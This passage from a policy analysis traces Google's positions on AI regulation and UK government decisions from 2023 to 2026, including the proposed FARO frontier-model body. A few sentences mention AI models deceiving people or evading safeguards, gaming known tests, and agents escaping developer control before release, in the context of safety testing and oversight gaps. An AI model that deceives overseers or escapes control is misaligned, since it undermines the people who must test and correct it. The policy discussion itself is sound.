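Google's plan would have required the deployer to document the tool's intended use and known risks and get an independent assessment before patients used it. The medical regulator would have compared the tool with the staff who currently do triage, and the hub could have advised on the tests. But the plan leaves it unclear whether the deployer is the software firm, which chose to use the model for triage, or the hospital, which chose to use the tool on patients. After the failure, the regulator could have penalised a deployer that had not complied, after giving it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Google proposed no duty on the developer to repair the model.

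Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would have needed a licence to create the model if it was likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe, and might have had to assess its risks before deployment. Otherwise the licensing rules would not have applied, and the medical regulator would have dealt with the tool much as under the white paper. Even a licensed model might have given the bad advice, because OpenAI designed the scheme for significant risks to public safety, not for mistakes in one field. OpenAI did not explain in its NTIA comment what would happen to a licence after an incident, but Altman had told senators that the agency should be able to revoke one. Revoking a licence over one bad triage tool would be drastic, but the possibility would give a developer good reason to fix its model.

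Anthropic would have required the developer to register a large enough training run, disclose its test results and let outsiders red-team an advanced model before release. Those tests might still have missed the problem, because Anthropic was most concerned about abilities such as deception and weapons design. Its own terms of use added some protection by allowing medical uses only after further vetting of the customer. After the failure, the parties would have shared liability, partly according to how much the software firm had changed the model. Anthropic also wanted industry and government to design a system for reporting serious safety incidents, which might have revealed the same fault in other hospitals.

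Under all four plans, testing the triage tool as a medical product would have been the best chance to catch the error. This supports Google's argument for sector regulators. If the cause lay in the model itself, OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals would at least have given a public authority some power over the developer, provided the model was large or capable enough to be covered.

### What commercial interest can explain

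Each position could have had a commercial motive. Google sold models to other businesses, and Google's plan would have placed most of the duties on those businesses. Meta released its LLaMA models for others to run and adapt, which a licensing system could have restricted. OpenAI's models were widely considered the best in the industry, and licensing might have made it harder for new competitors to catch up. When Microsoft called for licences, Fortune reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The Lords committee later described that risk as "real and growing", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

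But a commercial motive can explain almost any position. If Google had asked for licences, critics could have accused it of trying to keep out smaller rivals. Google and Microsoft took different positions on licensing even though both ran large cloud businesses, sold AI to other companies and used it in their own products, so their size alone can't explain what they wanted.

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as CyberScoop noted, Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with billions of dollars in investment and cloud computing credits. Even so, under their own proposals, OpenAI would have needed permission for its most advanced future models, and Microsoft would have needed licences for its data centres. Anthropic's plan would likewise have subjected its own models to compulsory testing, although Anthropic was already paying for some of that work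 and a new competitor might not have been.

Meta had its own reasons to oppose licensing, but a small developer would probably find a licence harder to afford than Meta would.

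## What the government decided and how Google's position developed, 2023 to 2026

After the consultation closed, ministers returned to the question of what to ask of the companies that build the most capable models, which the white paper had postponed. In September 2023, before the AI safety summit, the Technology Secretary asked these companies for their safety policies. Google DeepMind published an answer describing its voluntary practices with frontier models, which left open how much of them the law should require.

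### What Google DeepMind told the Lords

On 21 November 2023, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. In this evidence, published as *Large language models* (2023), he welcomed the UK's approach. He argued that rules for self-driving cars need knowledge of transport, and that rules for medicine and finance likewise need knowledge of those fields. Rules for entertainment could be lighter, he said, because the risks are smaller. He added that the law already covers many misuses of AI, though AI may let people commit them on a larger scale.

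Ghahramani was more enthusiastic about outside testing of models than Google's policy staff had been in June. He said having third parties such as AISI assess the risks was "incredibly valuable", and he hoped the institute would be running quickly. When a committee member asked whether testing before release could give enough assurance, he replied that the work had to continue afterwards. However, he was describing cooperation and did not ask for a law requiring testing.

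He also warned the peers not to confuse models with systems. Someone who knew all of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters still would not know how it affects people, because that depends on the product and the safeguards built around it. This is a good reason to expect little from publishing a model's internal details, but a weaker argument against testing the model, since a tester can find out whether it will help with a cyberattack without understanding its parameters. Safeguards in a product also do nothing once people can run the model without them. Ghahramani told the committee, when discussing copyright, that people can do whatever they want with a model after an open release.

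### The reply of February 2024

On 6 February 2024, the UK government published its reply to the 409 written responses. It kept the five principles, left existing regulators to apply them and proposed no immediate legislation. It had set up the central function and was recruiting a team to assess risks across sectors.

The government gave regulators £10 million to build their AI skills and tools. This was part of a package worth over £100 million, of which nearly £90 million was for research hubs and a partnership with the United States, according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Ministers asked key regulators, including those for communications and competition, to publish plans by 30 April. Each plan would set out the AI risks in the regulator's field, its current expertise and what it would do over the next year. Google had asked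 for similar reports in its May 2023 policy paper.

The bigger change was that ministers now made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations building highly capable general-purpose AI, in effect the developers of frontier models. In March 2023 they had thought it too early to regulate foundation models specifically. Under these requirements, frontier developers would be accountable for making their models sufficiently safe, while sector regulators would still make the rules for how AI is used.

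The government set no date for legislation. It expected every country to need some mandatory measures eventually, but argued that acting before it understood the risks would sacrifice benefits and make it harder to adapt to new dangers. It promised to legislate when it was "confident that it is the right thing to do", which left ministers free to wait indefinitely.

### Why endorsement does not show influence

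In her foreword, Michelle Donelan wrote that "Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the UK's approach". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, welcomed the reply the day it came out. She said the "hub and spoke model" would let the UK benefit from regulators' expertise, and she particularly supported giving them more resources.

Ibrahim applied Google's label to a design that already existed, so the wording doesn't show that the UK adopted Google's plan. The white paper had combined central support with sector regulators in March 2023, more than two months before Google recommended a hub and spokes to NTIA. The extra help for regulators doesn't show Google's influence either, because the white paper had already recognised that some of them lacked technical staff.

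The four companies Donelan cited also disagreed about how to regulate frontier models. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had supported licences for powerful models, and Anthropic had wanted compulsory outside testing. Google's written proposals included neither. All four could support sector regulators for everyday uses of AI, so their endorsement is weak evidence of what they wanted for frontier models.

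The main departure from the white paper was the case for binding duties on developers, which Google had not asked for in its public recommendations. Ibrahim didn't mention it in her statement, but two policy researchers quoted in the same press release did. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the recognition that new legislation would be needed, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was pleased that the government had acknowledged a gap in how developers build and release the most powerful systems. Google may still have influenced the reply in private, but no document has come to light that would show this, such as a draft that officials changed after meeting the company.

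### Voluntary promises and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Because the government had not placed binding duties on developers, it depended on their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement on managing severe risks from advanced models. The Conservatives lost power two months later, and the new Labour government continued to rely on the agreement.

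Those promises came into question in 2025, when Google let the public use a "preview" of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The six-page card came three weeks later. In August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of violating its commitments. Google DeepMind had already told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

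The disagreement depends largely on whether a preview counts as a release. Google had long treated public use as part of its testing, as Jen Gennai told MPs in 2023, and a preview can reveal faults that the company's own staff miss. But people outside Google used Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without a model card describing what the company had found. If reporting is meant to let outsiders judge a model before they are exposed to its risks, the lawmakers had the better argument.

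No regulator was responsible for settling the matter. In July, an MP had asked the government for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Google: Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers.

In December 2025 the government and Google DeepMind agreed a memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum sets out how two parties intend to work together and does not give a regulator power over a company.

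### Google's view of the UK in January 2026

Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in January 2026 that the UK was "taking the right approach". The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, has 2025 in its header, but the members discuss events of January 2026. Like Google in 2023, Walden wanted regulation to be specific to each sector, so that the bodies that oversee tax advisers, for example, would write the guidance for advisers who use AI.

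The committee pressed Walden on who should be responsible when a model generates false information. A police force had relied on output from a Google competitor's model about a football match that never took place, and its chief constable had since stepped down. Walden said responsibility should vary between developers, deployers and users according to the harm and who was most to blame. If a user deliberately created and spread prohibited content, she thought it unreasonable to blame the developer, or even the deployer.

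That is less one-sided than Google's 2023 position, which put most of the responsibility on the deployer. But her example was easy because the user had caused the harm on purpose, whereas the police had apparently believed what the model told them. Baroness Kennedy asked why the companies that make the profit should not be responsible, since they would then make sure their products were good enough. Walden repeated that responsibility depended on the harm, but gave no rule for deciding.

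### A regulator for frontier models

By June 2026 Google was proposing a regulator for frontier models in the United States, though not in the UK. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The AI industry would pay for it and a federal department would oversee it. Google based the idea partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency.

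A company would join once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggested 10²⁶ floating-point operations of training as an initial test for membership, the figure Anthropic had suggested to NTIA in 2023. Like Anthropic, Google considered computing power a poor measure of risk. It wanted to replace the figure promptly with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

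Each member would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, matching safeguards, security for unreleased models and plans for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, it would have to attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Independent auditors would check each year whether the company had followed its own procedures.

Like the audits Google had suggested in 2023, these would examine a company's procedures, not its models. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to the findings before the report was finished, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Google accepted that independent auditors might eventually have to examine models, but only after the FARO had agreed technical standards for this.

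On 14 July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The essay proposed a US body to review frontier models, based on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

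The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design them at first, but Hassabis wanted the body to build its own secret tests. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it safer. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

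Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, leaders of other laboratories and European officials. He hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year. In June the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". A predictable test would protect developers from such interventions and the public from dangerous models.

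Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal of the same type, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his plan as a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, and compared it to the US aviation regulator.

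### How far this departed from the 2023 objection

In 2023 Google had objected that a "Department of AI" would write rules before anyone had put a model to a particular use. The FARO would write such rules for frontier models. It could also enforce them, whereas Google had wanted its hub only to advise. The obligations would fall on the developer before release, although Google had previously emphasised what the deployer knows and should do.

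Google could argue that it had not contradicted itself. In May 2023 it had raised the possibility of extra oversight for AI above a threshold of size or capability, and the new body would leave banks and hospitals to their own regulators. For AI below the frontier, Google still preferred existing law to a new regulatory system, with some additions such as federal rules to protect children who use chatbots. It still wanted to protect confidential information and give companies time to correct problems.

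Even so, the change is substantial, because a body with enforceable rules, unlike the advisory hub, could make a developer fix a dangerous model, at least if it covered that model. The drawback is that the regulated companies would pay for their regulator and have seats on its board. Google expected independent directors and government supervision to balance this. Hassabis told Axios he wanted independent members to hold a majority, which Google's paper did not specify.

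Both proposals also focus on release, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months, for example to write code for its successor, before either check applied. Google's frameworks would cover the security of unreleased models, but theft is only one of the risks. An AI agent can also escape its developer's control and do damage before it is released.

Neither Google nor Hassabis asked the UK to create a similar body. But Google hoped other governments would sign reciprocity agreements, so that a model verified by the FARO would count as verified in their countries too. If the UK signed one, it could get independently checked models without passing its own testing law. It would also be relying on an American body's standards.

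### UK law at the end of 2026

The UK still had no law on frontier AI safety in late 2026. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. For example, the government had no statutory power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting system and no adequate power to halt a deployment. AISI, which had become the AI Security Institute in 2025, was an internationally recognised testing centre, but it was not a regulator and depended on developers' cooperation. The committee's recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

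Ministers had been moving towards narrower rules. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far regulation should go. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It was also considering how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control.

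A week later the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. MPs considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, when Business Quarter published *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

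The government did not want a general duty to test frontier models before release, whatever the clause allows. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a duty on 6 December, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He argued that a UK law could lead to Britain losing access to the most advanced models, and that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials reportedly also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Days before Reynolds rejected the duty, the head of MI6, the UK's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

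Reynolds's concern is reasonable, since most leading developers are in the United States or China and could delay or withhold their products. But his claim that rules were no use with no one to regulate is less convincing, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Its chief executive had proposed that frontier models eventually be required to pass a test before entering the US market. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.
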